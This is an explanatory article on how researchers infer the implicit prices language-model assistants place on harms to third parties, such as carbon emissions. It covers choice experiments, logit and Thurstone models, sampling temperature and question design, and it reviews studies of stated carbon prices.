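# The prices language models implicitly put on harm to third parties and the environment

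## External costs, prices and the choices an assistant makes for its user

Language model assistants choose flights, delivery slots and products for their users, and many of these choices harm other people, animals or the climate. When an assistant chooses between a cheaper option and a less harmful one, it decides whether avoiding the harm is worth the extra money its user would pay. Researchers can infer a price for the harm from such choices, much as economists do with people, even when no such price appears in the model's text.

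Suppose a user asks for a return ticket from New York to Los Angeles. One flight costs $400 and has listed emissions of 450 kg of carbon dioxide. Another costs $420 and has listed emissions of 410 kg, and the two are otherwise alike. These figures come from a longer list of flights that Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues gave to six models in 2024 for *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025). The share of runs in which a model chose the flight with the lowest emissions ranged from zero to about half.

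An airline fare pays for the seat, the fuel and the crew, but it may leave out most or all of the damage done by the flight's carbon dioxide. Economists use the term externality, or external cost, for a cost that falls on people, animals or the environment outside the transaction. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an introduction for the International Monetary Fund, treats externalities as a case where prices do not fully capture costs. A third party is anyone affected by the assistant's choice other than the user and the seller, which for carbon dioxide means practically everyone.

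Arthur Pigou, the economist whose work in the 1920s made the idea widely known, proposed a tax equal to the external cost of one more unit of pollution. With that tax in the fare, an assistant could book the cheapest ticket and the harm would already be in the sum. Without it, somebody has to weigh 40 kg against 20 dollars, and a user who has handed over the booking may never notice that the weighing took place. (Where a tax or a permit covers part of the damage, an assistant that adds the whole damage to the fare counts that part twice.)

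### How one choice bounds a price

Suppose the assistant books the $400 flight. It has declined to spend $20 to avoid 40 kg, or 0.04 of a tonne, and 20 divided by 0.04 is 500. So this choice puts the price of a tonne below $500. Booking the $420 flight would have put it at $500 or more. In general, if the cleaner option costs Δm more and avoids Δe tonnes, then

choosing the cheaper option means p ≤ Δm/Δe, and choosing the cleaner one means p ≥ Δm/Δe,

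where p is the price per tonne. A second choice narrows the range. Raise the cleaner fare to $440 and the threshold becomes $1,000 a tonne, so an assistant that pays the extra $20 but refuses the extra $40 has a price somewhere between $500 and $1,000. The implied price is the amount of money per unit of harm at which the choices switch from one option to the other.

A model can have an implied price without doing any of this arithmetic, because the price describes the pattern of its choices, whatever causes that pattern. For example, a model that follows the rule "always book the cheapest" puts an implied price of zero on carbon, even though the rule doesn't mention carbon.

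A single bound is also weak evidence. A model that valued a tonne of emissions at 300 euros would still book the $400 flight, so booking it doesn't show indifference to the climate. *Greener Than Humans?* (Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues, 2026) uses that figure, a German damage estimate, for comparison. The division works only if fare and emissions are the only differences that matter. If the more expensive flight also leaves at a better hour, some of the $20 pays for the departure time.

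Economists measure such sums in two ways. Willingness to pay is the most someone would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a harm. Willingness to accept is the least compensation someone would take to put up with a harm or inconvenience. In the flight example, willingness to pay applies if the user starts from the $400 ticket and is deciding whether to pay $20 more to emit 40 kg less. Willingness to accept applies if the user already holds the $420 ticket and the airline offers $20 back for moving to the dirtier flight.

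People often treat the two offers differently, though someone who cared only about the end states, which are identical, would not. Which measure is proper depends on who has a right to the thing at stake. Economic guidance doesn't always distinguish the terms. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guidelines for Preparing Economic Analyses* (EPA, 2024) uses "willingness to pay" for both.

Both terms fit an assistant imperfectly, because it has no money of its own and the $20 belongs to the user. When the assistant takes the refund, the user keeps the cash and third parties bear the extra emissions. In the textbook case of willingness to accept, the person who bears the harm receives the compensation.

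It may be clearer to speak of an exchange rate, meaning how much of one good or harm a model trades for a unit of another. An implied price is an exchange rate with money on one side, but an exchange rate doesn't have to involve money. For example, an assistant that chooses a connection two hours slower to save 40 kg of emissions has traded its user's time at 20 kg an hour.

### Asking for a price and watching a choice

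The UK's Department for Work and Pensions describes stated preference as the use of specially constructed questionnaires to estimate what people would pay or accept for an outcome. Revealed preference infers these values from behaviour. For example, an economist might compare house prices under a flight path with those a few streets away, and take the difference as what buyers pay for quiet.

A stated price is the figure a language model gives when asked directly what a harm costs or should cost. Kunkel and colleagues, for example, asked 31 models how many euros emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide should cost. Their question concerns only the external cost, since it doesn't involve a user giving anything up.

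Other researchers infer prices from the choices models make. Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, had models pick between hotel rooms that differed in price, view, floor and other features, and estimated how many Hong Kong dollars each feature was worth. Cedro, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues (2025), in *Cash or Comfort?*, offered money in return for the user's waiting, walking, hunger or pain and recorded when the model accepted. The first study measures willingness to pay and the second willingness to accept, but both involve only the user's own money and comfort. The flight task is much closer to the subject here because it weighs the user's money against the interests of a third party.

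In economists' usage, not all inferred prices count as "revealed". A person who picks between two imaginary hotel rooms on a questionnaire is giving a stated preference, because nobody pays for the room or sleeps in it. Most of the choices researchers have collected from models are of this kind, and Arunasalam and colleagues grant that both the models and the people in their study made simulated decisions. An implied price from a test prompt is closer to behaviour than a stated price, but a purchase that an assistant carried out with a real card would be nearer to revealed preference.

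### Why the raw datum is a frequency

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. In a process called sampling, the software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The flight prompt requires a single letter as the answer, so one draw more or less decides the booking. If the model gives 70% to the cheap flight and 30% to the clean one, it will book the cheap flight in about seven out of ten runs of the same prompt.

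A setting called temperature sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. Each token i has a raw score zᵢ, and the software divides the scores by the temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

At temperature T = 1, the model's probabilities are unchanged. At T = 0.5, the 70% in the example becomes about 84%. At T = 0, by convention, the software always takes the most probable token, so a model that gives an answer a 70% probability and one that gives it 99% will both produce that answer every time.

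Researchers have handled variation between runs in different ways. Arunasalam and colleagues ran each task 100 times at each model's default temperature. If the runs are independent, a share near one half then has a standard error of five percentage points. With five runs, the standard error would be about 22 points. Cedro and colleagues repeated each offer only five times, at temperature 1, so they varied the reward in 100 steps from 10 cents to 1,000 euros and fitted a curve through all the answers rather than relying on any one offer.

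Reusens and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0 and got variation by using 240 different pairs of rooms. This excluded OpenAI's GPT-5 family, which does not support temperature 0. Ten further runs at 0.7 gave broadly similar values, though with a wide spread for Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest of the three models.

Setting the temperature to 0 removes only the variation that comes from random sampling. Cedro and colleagues found an offer that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted at temperature 0 but rejected after a single white space in the prompt changed. They would have recorded a perfectly consistent answer if they had run only one of the two versions.

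Researchers infer the price from how often a model takes an option, over repeats of one prompt or over many similar ones. Cedro and colleagues define it as the reward at which the model accepts half the time. Choosing an option half the time at one fare doesn't establish a price of $500 a tonne, because a model that ignored both the fare and the emissions and answered at random would do the same. Establishing the price also requires showing that the frequency changes with the fare.

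### Four sources of the same choice

Suppose the assistant books the $420 flight in nine runs out of ten, and less often as the fare rises. These choices imply a price, but it is not yet clear whose price it is or what is being priced.

With no other information about the user, the model may be guessing that they, like many people, would pay $20 for a cleaner flight. The hotel study shows how much such a guess can change the implied price. When Reusens and colleagues described the user as a student travelling on as little money as possible, Gemini-3.1-Pro chose the cheapest room every time. When they described a business traveller whose company paid for everything, the model's implied price for access to the hotel club rose from about HK$850 to more than HK$92,000, nearly thirty times the price of the most expensive room on offer. The higher figure means that price had almost stopped affecting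 the model's choices, so it shouldn't be read as the value of the club's breakfast and cocktails.

Arunasalam and colleagues argue that an assistant should fit its choices to the user. In their example, if 60% of people would buy the greener product, the assistant should find out whether this user is one of them rather than buy it with 60% probability. This is reasonable, since the money is the user's. But an assistant that copies its user perfectly leaves the external cost as unpriced as it was when the user made the purchase.

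The model may instead give weight to the people harmed, whatever the user wants. Only this yields an externality price in the strict sense. One test is to state in the prompt that the user cares only about the fare. If the model still books the more expensive flight, a guess about the user's preferences is very unlikely to be the reason. If it switches to the cheaper flight, the result is harder to interpret, because a model trained to follow instructions might do so and still favour third parties when the user has not stated a preference.

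Beliefs about the facts come in as well, "belief" meaning here only what the model's output takes to be true. Let d be the damage per tonne in dollars, as the model would estimate it, and w the weight on a dollar of harm to others relative to a dollar of the user's. The switching price is then

p = w × d

and a price of $100 a tonne fits a model that puts the damage at $100 and counts it in full, and equally one that puts it at $400 and counts a quarter. Choices between flights cannot tell the two apart. Kunkel and colleagues go some way towards separating them by asking what a tonne costs society and, in another question, what it should cost. Most of the models gave the higher figure for the cost to society.

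Beliefs about the offer can matter just as much. In the *Cash or Comfort?* tests, some models turned down 1,000 euros for waiting zero minutes and, when asked why, described the offer as suspicious. If those remarks reflect the cause, a suspected catch is a more likely explanation than the literal reading, that avoiding a zero-minute wait is worth more than 1,000 euros to the user. An unusually cheap flight could trigger the same response.

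Last, the model may react to the mere mention of emissions. Including carbon dioxide in a list of flights hints that it is supposed to matter, and people pick up such hints too. In the hotel study, a longer and more flattering description of the harbour view nearly doubled the view's implied price for Gemini-3.1-Pro and more than quadrupled it for the two other models. Mentioning a detail can also have a larger effect than what the detail says. OpenAI's GPT-4o required €5.32 to accept an hour's wait for a user whose gender wasn't mentioned, €6.39 when Cedro and colleagues wrote that the user was female, and €6.15 when they wrote that the user was male.

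For the flights, changing the amount of emissions saved is a simple way to check whether the model is weighing the harm or just reacting to the word "emissions". If the cleaner flight saves 4 kg instead of 40, the acceptable premium should fall from $20 to $2 in the first case and stay about the same in the second.

These sources can act together, and an everyday prompt can't distinguish them. All six models in the study by Arunasalam and colleagues also chose substantially different options when the order of the list changed. A figure in dollars per tonne needs to be checked before anyone relies on it.

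The prices can be tested for coherence, stability and closeness to public estimates of what the harm costs. If they are coherent, a model that gives up an hour of the user's time to save 20 kg of emissions, and $10 to save the user an hour, should also give up $10 to save 20 kg. If they are stable, they should stay about the same when the request is reworded, translated or replaced by a different task. The public estimates differ widely, which makes the third test harder to interpret.

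## How a price is inferred from a model's answers

Researchers have four main ways to turn a model's answers into a price. They can ask the model for a figure, make it a series of yes-or-no offers, have it compare outcomes two at a time, or have it choose between options that differ in several respects. Each method has a formula for calculating the price and a typical way of going wrong.

### Asking for a figure

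The researcher asks, for example, how many dollars it should cost to emit a tonne of carbon dioxide, repeats the question n times and takes the median answer:

p̂ = median(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ)

The median is a safer summary of repeated runs than the mean. If nineteen runs give $100 and one gives $10,000, the mean is $595 and the median is still $100. Some answers will be ranges ("$50 to $200"), so the researcher needs a rule for turning a range into a single number, preferably chosen before seeing the answers.

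Asking a model what a tonne of emissions costs society, or what it should cost, doesn't reveal the weight w that the model's choices give to other people's losses. Models learn from text that includes published estimates of climate damage, so a model can repeat one of these estimates and still book the cheapest flight every time.

Changing the amount is an easy check here, as it is with the flights. Answers of $100 for one tonne and $150 for fifty don't reflect a constant price per tonne.

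### Yes-or-no offers

Here the researcher fixes the size of the harm and varies the money. Take a user who holds a ticket for the cleaner flight. The airline offers a refund of m dollars for moving to a flight that emits 40 kg more, and the assistant must answer yes or no. The researcher repeats the offer over a grid of sums, from a few cents to far more than anyone would expect to need, and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that rises from 0 to 1:

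P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b ln m)))

The number b sets how steeply acceptance rises with the refund, and a moves the whole curve left or right. Acceptance is 50% where a + b ln m = 0, so the switching sum is

m* = exp(−a/b).

With invented values of a = −4.16 and b = 2, m* is about $8. Dividing by 0.04 of a tonne gives $200 a tonne. The logarithm is convenient when the grid spans several orders of magnitude. In the grid that Cedro and colleagues used, each sum was about 10% larger than the one before.

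The researchers used a bootstrap to test how firm their prices were. They drew a new set of answers at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then refitted the curve, and did this 2,000 times. The spread of the 2,000 prices shows how much the result depends on chance in sampling, but not how much it depends on the wording of the questions, which was the same in every resample.

The method assumes that a model accepts more often as the sum of money rises. Some of the models Cedro and colleagues tested broke this assumption by tending to refuse rewards of exactly 10, 100 or 1,000 euros, and a smooth curve fitted to the answers hides these refusals. The price can also lie outside the range of sums offered. Mixtral 8x22B refused every sum offered for a painful shock, so its price was above 1,000 euros. The average price reported for that model over the four scenarios, about 253 euros,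 is what one gets by entering 1,000 for the shock, so it depends mostly on the highest sum offered.

A habit of answering "yes" is harder to spot. It raises a for every offer and so lowers the inferred price. In the example above, adding 1 to a takes the switching refund from $8 to about $4.85. The researcher could swap the order of two listed flights, but can't do that with a single offer. Reversing the deal helps somewhat. If the user starts with the dirtier flight and the assistant decides whether to pay m for the cleaner one, a habit of saying yes raises the price instead. But the reversal also replaces willingness to accept with willingness to pay, so a gap between the two results could come from the habit or from that change.

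### Pairwise comparisons and Thurstone's scale

Many outcomes don't come with a price tag or a natural offer. A researcher can still ask which of two outcomes the model prefers, repeat this for many pairs, and look for a set of utilities that reproduces the answers. ("Utility" here is just a number that is higher for outcomes the model chooses more often.)

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the standard way to do this in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). He studied comparisons of weights, shades of grey and samples of handwriting, where the same observer may judge A better than B on one occasion and worse on another. In his model, each item's value varies from one occasion to the next, following a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and the observer picks the item whose value is higher at the time.

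Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied the model to language models. They described two states of the world, required an answer of "A" or "B", put each pair in both orders and counted the answers. If outcome x has mean utility μₓ and standard deviation σₓ, and y has μᵧ and σᵧ, then the difference between two independent draws is also normal, with mean μₓ − μᵧ and variance σₓ² + σᵧ². The probability that x comes out ahead is therefore

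P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. For example, if the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the argument is about 0.71 and the model should choose x in 76% of comparisons. A computer searches for the values of μ and σ that best fit all the observed frequencies.

These utilities have no natural zero and no natural unit. Suppose someone multiplies every μ and every σ by a positive number k and then adds h to every μ. The formula becomes

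(kμₓ + h − kμᵧ − h) / √(k²σₓ² + k²σᵧ²) = (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)

The h cancels in the difference and the k cancels in the fraction, so both sets of numbers predict the same choices and no amount of data can distinguish them. Thurstone dealt with this by setting one item's value to zero and using its spread as the unit. This leaves 2n − 2 unknowns for n items, and since n items make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, he needed at least four items to solve for them.

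The ratio of two utilities therefore has no meaning. An outcome with utility 2 isn't twice as good as one with utility 1, because adding 10 to both gives 12 and 11, which describe the same preferences. If the researcher has only a ranking and no frequencies, only the order of the utilities has meaning, because any change of scale that keeps the order describes the same preferences, as Mazeika and colleagues note.

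To get an exchange rate, the researcher has to put known quantities of both goods on the same scale. For a carbon price, the list should include outcomes such as "the user loses $10", "the user loses $30" and "an extra 100 kg of carbon dioxide enters the air", each as a change from the same starting point. Suppose the fit gives them utilities of −0.2, −1.0 and −0.6 (invented numbers). If utility falls in a straight line between the $10 and $30 losses, the emissions are as bad as losing $20, which makes $200 a tonne. Doubling all three utilities and adding 5 gives 4.6, 3.0 and 3.8, and the answer is still $20, because the price doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit. It does depend on the line or curve the researcher draws between the two losses.

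Distances inferred from percentages can also be wrong when items have different spreads. *Equally Often Noticed Differences*, another paper by Thurstone, has an example with three handwriting samples. Observers prefer B to A 71% of the time and C to B 71% of the time, but the gap between B and C is 1.5 times the gap between A and B because judgments of C fluctuate more. Assuming that every item had the same spread would make the two gaps appear equal.

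The method also needs the model's choices to vary between runs. If the model chooses x over y every time, the researcher can infer from the fit that it values x more, but not by how much. Position bias can also look like indifference, because a model that always picks the first option will choose x half the time once the researcher has swapped the order and pooled the counts. It is therefore worth checking the results for each order separately before pooling them.

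### Varying several attributes at once

An assistant arranging a delivery usually has to weigh more than money and emissions. A logit choice model handles several attributes together by giving each a weight.

The economist Daniel McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, starts from Thurstone's idea that a person draws a random utility for each alternative and picks the alternative with the highest. He then lets the average utility depend on measured attributes. Normally distributed noise around that average gives the probit model. The logit model instead uses the extreme value distribution, which is slightly different and gives the choice probabilities a short formula. Train (2003), in the textbook chapter *Logit*, calls it by far the easiest and most widely used discrete choice model. He credits McFadden (1974) with the proof that the formula requires this distribution. That paper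 first circulated as a working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972).

For a delivery with cost C in dollars, waiting time T in hours and emissions E in kilograms, the known part of the utility is

V = β_C·C + β_T·T + β_E·E

and the probability of choosing delivery A over delivery B is

P(A) = exp(V_A) / (exp(V_A) + exp(V_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(V_A − V_B))).

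All three weights should be negative, since the user would rather pay less and wait less, and a model that gives any weight to the climate will favour lower emissions. The researcher collects a few hundred of the model's choices from different pairs of options, then finds the weights that make those choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

The price of a kilogram comes from asking what extra cost would exactly offset a saving in emissions. Paying ΔC more changes V by β_C·ΔC, and saving e kilograms changes it by −β_E·e. The two cancel when β_C·ΔC = β_E·e, so

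price per kilogram = ΔC / e = β_E / β_C.

Software guides often write the rule with a minus sign. *Utility Models in the Preference & WTP Space*, for instance, calculates willingness to pay by dividing the attribute's coefficient by minus the price coefficient. This gives what the user would pay for more of something good, such as a better view. The price of avoiding a kilogram of emissions doesn't need the extra minus sign, because the emissions and price coefficients are both negative and their ratio is positive.

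### An invented example with deliveries

The numbers in this example are invented and don't come from any model. An assistant has to arrange the delivery of a heavy piece of furniture. The researcher has collected its choices between many pairs of deliveries, and the fit gives

β_C = −0.50 per dollar, β_T = −1.00 per hour, β_E = −0.10 per kilogram.

The price of emissions is 0.10 / 0.50 = $0.20 per kilogram, or $200 a tonne. The price of waiting is 1.00 / 0.50 = $2 an hour. Emissions can also be compared with waiting without using money. Dividing the emissions weight by the waiting weight gives 0.10 / 1.00 = 0.1 of an hour, so the assistant makes its user wait 6 minutes to save a kilogram of emissions.

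The table shows what these weights imply for five pairs.

| Delivery A | Delivery B | V_A − V_B | Share choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12, 2 hours, 30 kg | $15, 4 hours, 10 kg | 1.5 | 82% |
| $12, 2 hours, 30 kg | $16, 2 hours, 10 kg | 0 | 50% |
| $12, 2 hours, 30 kg | $10, 3 hours, 30 kg | 0 | 50% |
| $12, 2 hours, 30 kg | $12, 4 hours, 10 kg | 0 | 50% |
| $12, 2 hours, 10 kg | $15, 4 hours, 30 kg | 5.5 | 99.6% |

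In the top row, delivery A saves the user $3 and two hours, which together are worth $7 at $2 an hour. It also emits 20 kg more, which counts as a $4 loss at $0.20 a kilogram. Delivery A is therefore ahead by $3, and multiplying that by the weight of 0.50 per dollar gives the 1.5 in the table.

The three rows at 50% correspond to the three exchange rates. The assistant is evenly split between an extra $4 and an extra 20 kg of emissions, between an extra $2 and an extra hour, and between two extra hours and an extra 20 kg. In the last row, delivery B is worse in every respect, so the assistant should almost never choose it.

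### Why decisiveness cancels

Two models can have the same prices and still differ in how reliably they act on them. Doubling all three weights in the example raises the share choosing A in the top row from 82% to 95%, while dividing them by five lowers it to 57%. The price is $200 a tonne in all three cases, because multiplying β_E and β_C by the same factor doesn't change their ratio.

In general, the logit formula contains a scale factor s that multiplies the whole utility:

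P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s(V_A − V_B)))

and the data only ever reveal the products sβ_C, sβ_T and sβ_E. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, points out that this is why analysts usually set the scale to 1, and adds that the scale doesn't cease to exist because the data can't identify it. A large s means choices that follow the utilities closely, and a small s means choices close to a coin toss. Then

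(sβ_E) / (sβ_C) = β_E / β_C.

Sampling temperature is one source of such a factor. If the model answers with a single letter and the logit formula describes its probabilities at temperature 1, then sampling at temperature T divides the difference in utility by T. This scales all the weights equally, so the prices, which are ratios of weights, don't change.

Sampling adds no randomness at temperature 0, so Reusens and colleagues use the random part of the utility to represent anything outside the listed attributes that affects the model's choice between two particular hotel rooms.

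For the same reason, comparing raw weights between models is a mistake. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) fitted a logit model to the hotel bookings of 28 language models and found that those with large weights on price tended to have large weights on review scores too, mostly because they chose more consistently. Only the ratio of the two weights showed which models favoured cheaper rooms and which favoured better-reviewed ones. Like the hotel study by Reusens and colleagues, it covers only the user's side of the trade-off.

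A ratio becomes unreliable when its denominator is close to zero. Suppose the cost weight of −0.50 has a standard error of 0.20. A 95% interval then runs from about −0.9 to −0.1. Even if the emissions weight were known exactly, the price could be anything from about $110 to nearly $1,000 a tonne. Cost weights near zero produced the extreme hotel prices for the traveller on company expenses. If the cost weight is positive, the formula still returns a number, but it isn't a price, and Reusens and colleagues left out models and prompts where this happened.

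The opposite problem arises when the model always follows a rule, such as taking the cheapest room. Increasing the weight on cost then keeps improving the fit, so the estimate never settles on a final value. Statisticians call this perfect separation. The choices give only a bound on the price, as a single booking does.

The form of the price term matters as well. A constant weight per dollar means that $8 is as hard to part with on a $12 delivery as on a $1,200 one. Kireyev also tried a version with the logarithm of the price, in which equal percentages count equally. Among the 21 models that preferred lower prices, each version fitted ten better, with one tie. Under the logarithmic version, the price of a kilogram is

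(β_E / β_lnC) × C

and so it grows in proportion to the bill. Kireyev had to choose a reference rate of $250 a night before he could state any value in dollars. A carbon price from such a fit would need a reference fare next to it.

McFadden's survey describes another limit, which appears when a list has more than two options. The logit formula implies that the odds between two alternatives stay the same whatever else is on offer. In his example, people split evenly between a bicycle and a pony, and are then offered a second bicycle that differs only in colour. One would expect half of them still to choose the pony and the rest to split between the bicycles, but the formula predicts a third for each option. Delivery sites often list many nearly identical slots, so a formula fitted to pairs may predict too many choices of whichever kind of delivery has the most slots.

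### Choosing the questions

A good fit doesn't make up for badly chosen questions. For carbon, the most common danger is that the surcharges offered are far too large. At $200 a tonne, saving 40 kg is worth only $8, so an assistant that takes the climate fairly seriously will still choose the cheaper flight over one that saves 40 kg but costs $20 more. The table gives the surcharge at which an assistant with a given carbon price would choose each flight half the time.

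| Price per tonne | 10 kg saved | 40 kg saved | 400 kg saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $0.50 | $2 | $20 |
| $200 | $2 | $8 | $80 |
| $500 | $5 | $20 | $200 |
| $1,000 | $10 | $40 | $400 |

If every surcharge for saving 40 kg is $20 or more, an assistant with a price of $50 a tonne and one with a price of $450 will give the same answers. The surcharges must range from well below the amount implied by the lowest price of interest to well above the amount implied by the highest. Waiting times must also cover a wide enough range. In the delivery example, saving 20 kg is worth a two-hour wait, so if the test offered only delays of a day or more, the assistant would never choose to wait.

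It helps to use more than one column of the table, because a surcharge of $2 on a $400 fare may be too small to affect the choice, however much it cuts emissions, while $80 for 400 kg is hard to overlook. If the inferred price is $200 a tonne at 400 kg and $1,000 at 40 kg, the assistant may be reacting more to the size of the surcharge than to the emissions. It is also sensible to avoid round sums, or at least to mix them with others, given what Cedro and colleagues saw at 10, 100 and 1,000 euros.

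Pairs near the switching point are the most informative. In a logit model, the information that one choice carries about the difference in utility is P(1 − P), which is 0.25 at an even split and about 0.01 when the model chooses one option 99% of the time. One choice near the switching point therefore gives about as much information as 25 of these lopsided ones. A researcher can start with a coarse grid, see roughly where the choices change, and ask the remaining questions there. Mazeika and colleagues did something similar for their 500 outcomes, which make 124,750 possible pairs, by choosing each new comparison based on the answers so far.

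The attributes also need to vary independently. If the cleaner delivery is always slower by exactly an hour for every 10 kg of emissions saved, no fit can separate a dislike of emissions from a preference for waiting. Kireyev drew a new price within each hotel's range every time the hotel appeared, and Reusens and colleagues paired 480 possible rooms at random. Both designs let the fit separate the weights, though neither copies a real market, where better rooms cost more.

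#### Order and dominated options

Every pair should appear in both orders, and the fit should include a constant c for the option in first place:

P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + V_first − V_second)))

If c = 1, the assistant would choose A in the top row of the delivery table 92% of the time when A comes first and 62% when it comes second. When the data include both orders, the constant captures the effect of order and keeps it from distorting the weights on cost, time and emissions. Averaging the two shares gives 77%, lower than the 82% that the attributes alone imply, so pooling the orders this way makes the assistant look less decisive than it is.

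The constant can't correct for position when a model's answers depend on nothing else. Kireyev excluded any model that picked the first of two options less than 15% or more than 85% of the time, which removed five of his 28 models. Those five gave valid letters as answers, so the software would have processed them without an error message.

To check whether the model is reading the attributes at all, researchers can include dominated options, which are worse than the alternative in at least one respect and better in none. The last pair in the delivery table is an example. If the assistant chooses the more expensive, slower and more polluting delivery in one run out of ten, something other than the three attributes is affecting its choices, and researchers should explain this before estimating the prices more precisely. In the study by Cedro and colleagues, offers of money for waiting zero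 minutes served as this kind of check, and the refusals exposed a problem that the fitted prices would have hidden. Dominated pairs carry little information about the price itself, so a few are enough.

An unexpected answer to such a pair can reflect an inference about quality rather than an error. Several of Kireyev's models slightly favoured rooms that were not quite the cheapest, perhaps because a very low price suggested a bad room. For deliveries, the prompt can guard against this by stating that the goods, the carrier and the reliability are identical.

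#### Moving the harm from the user to someone else

A carbon price from any of these methods still mixes the damage d with the weight w on other people. To separate them, the researcher can place the same harm on the user in some trials and on a third party in others. This works for noise but not for carbon dioxide, because carbon dioxide's damage spreads over the whole world and the user's share is negligible. For example, a delivery van can keep its engine running for an hour at night under the user's bedroom window or under a neighbour's, and the assistant can choose whether to pay extra for a quiet van.

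Let d be the damage from the noisy hour. When the user bears it, the assistant should pay up to d, and when the neighbour bears it, up to w × d. Then

w = (price when the neighbour bears it) / (price when the user bears it)

and d cancels. If the assistant pays up to $6 to spare the user and up to $1.50 to spare the neighbour (invented figures again), it gives the neighbour's sleep a quarter of the weight of the user's. This holds whether or not $6 is a sensible price for an hour of noise. If both kinds of noise appear as separate attributes in one logit model, the cost weight cancels too, and w is simply one noise coefficient divided by the other.

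Only the victim must differ between the two cases. In both, the user pays and one person loses sleep, and the two descriptions should be equally long and vivid. Even then, a low regard for neighbours may not explain the whole gap. The assistant might assume, for instance, that the neighbour is a heavy sleeper, or that a noisy van will get the user into trouble with the landlord. The prompt can rule out the more obvious of these assumptions.

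#### Stating what the user wants

Researchers should state the user's wishes in some trials and omit them in others. Besides describing the traveller, Reusens and colleagues tried listing one or three of the traveller's earlier choices. For an external cost, the most useful users to describe are probably one who cares only about the bill, one who wants the cleaner option within reason, and one who names a price.

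Researchers can test the method by stating a price in the prompt. If a researcher writes that the user will pay up to $100 to avoid a tonne of emissions, the fitted price should be near $100. If it is $300, either the assistant isn't following the instruction or the questions are distorting the result, and the price from the trials without an instruction is suspect too. The researcher can repeat the test at $50 and $500. If the fitted price stays near $200 each time, the assistant isn't acting on the user's wishes, and the price must come from something else in the model or the prompt.

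## What models say pollution should cost

The largest set of stated prices for pollution comes from Kunkel and colleagues, who gave one questionnaire to 31 models. Seventeen were proprietary models from the ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, and 14 were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Four of the five authors work at the Research Institute for Sustainability in Potsdam or the German Environment Agency.

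Most of the questions came from a survey of environmental awareness that the German environment ministry and agency have commissioned every two years since 1996. The researchers added eleven questions about money and the environment, covering carbon dioxide, nitrogen, phosphorus, fresh water and ecosystems. They based the added questions loosely on the planetary boundaries framework, which proposes safe limits for global processes such as climate change and nutrient pollution.

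The questions were in German, and each followed a short instruction to answer from the best information available with a single number and no explanation. The instruction also stated, in case it mattered, that the user lived in a two-person household in a large German city. Requiring only a number avoids having to interpret ranges, but the answer then can't show which estimate the model is using.

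The researchers set the temperature to 0, so each model gives effectively one answer per question. At 0.1 the answers varied by about 5% on average, but that setting still suppresses most of the spread. Suppose a model gives one figure a 60% probability at temperature 1 and another figure 30%, and each figure is a single token. The odds between them are 2 to 1 at temperature 1, but 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, at temperature 0.1, so the second figure almost never appears.

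The analysis excluded eight other models. Five failed simple factual questions, such as whether Paris is in Spain and whether Konrad Adenauer, West Germany's first chancellor, sang in a punk band. The other three changed their multiple-choice answers when the order of the options changed. These filters are sensible, but a model can pass both and still be poor at pricing the harm from a tonne of phosphorus.

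### A tonne of carbon dioxide

Most of the models priced a tonne of carbon dioxide at between 50 and 200 euros, and eleven gave a price of 100 euros or less. Most of these prices are well below the German Environment Agency's damage estimate of 300 euros, and the eleven lowest are roughly in line with European permit prices. The paper plots the individual models but doesn't tabulate their prices, though the responses are in an open dataset, *Benchmark Dataset for Environmental Values and Sustainability Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

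These sums are small for a single purchase. Even at 200 euros a tonne, the 40 kg saved by the cleaner flight to Los Angeles is worth only 8 euros.

The low prices seem at odds with the paper's main finding, that 19 of the 31 models scored above the average German on the survey's questions about both feelings and opinions. But agreeing that the state of the environment is worrying doesn't commit a model to any particular price, and the stated prices were only weakly related to the other measures. Kunkel and colleagues found no systematic connection between a model's answers on sustainability and its size, release year or country of origin.

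### What a tonne costs and what it should cost

The researchers asked models what emissions of carbon dioxide, nitrogen and phosphorus cost society and what they should cost. Pigou's rule sets the right tax equal to the damage from one more unit, so under it the two answers would be the same. For carbon dioxide, most models either gave equal figures or put the cost to society higher.

Kunkel and colleagues suggest that the words "should cost" raise considerations beyond the damage, such as trade-offs within society. If so, the lower figure is a judgement about policy. A government might, for example, keep a carbon price below the cost of the damage because poorer households would struggle to pay their heating bills at a higher price.

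A model could also produce the gap without weighing anything, by repeating typical numbers from two kinds of text. Text about what carbon costs society is often about damage estimates, while text about what emitters pay, or ought to pay, is often about taxes and permits, where the numbers tend to be lower. The eleven answers near the permit price fit both this explanation and the first one. Because the models were told to give only a number, their answers include no reasoning that might have helped to decide between the two.

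A model's answer about what a tonne should cost refers to a price that every emitter would pay, probably by law. Whether one user should pay extra voluntarily, while everyone else carries on as before, is a separate question. The ratio of that price to the model's estimate of what a tonne costs society is therefore not a reliable measure of w, the weight the model puts on other people's losses. For example, a model that gives 120 euros for the price and 200 for the cost to society does not necessarily have a w of 0.6.

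### Nitrogen, phosphorus, water and ecosystems

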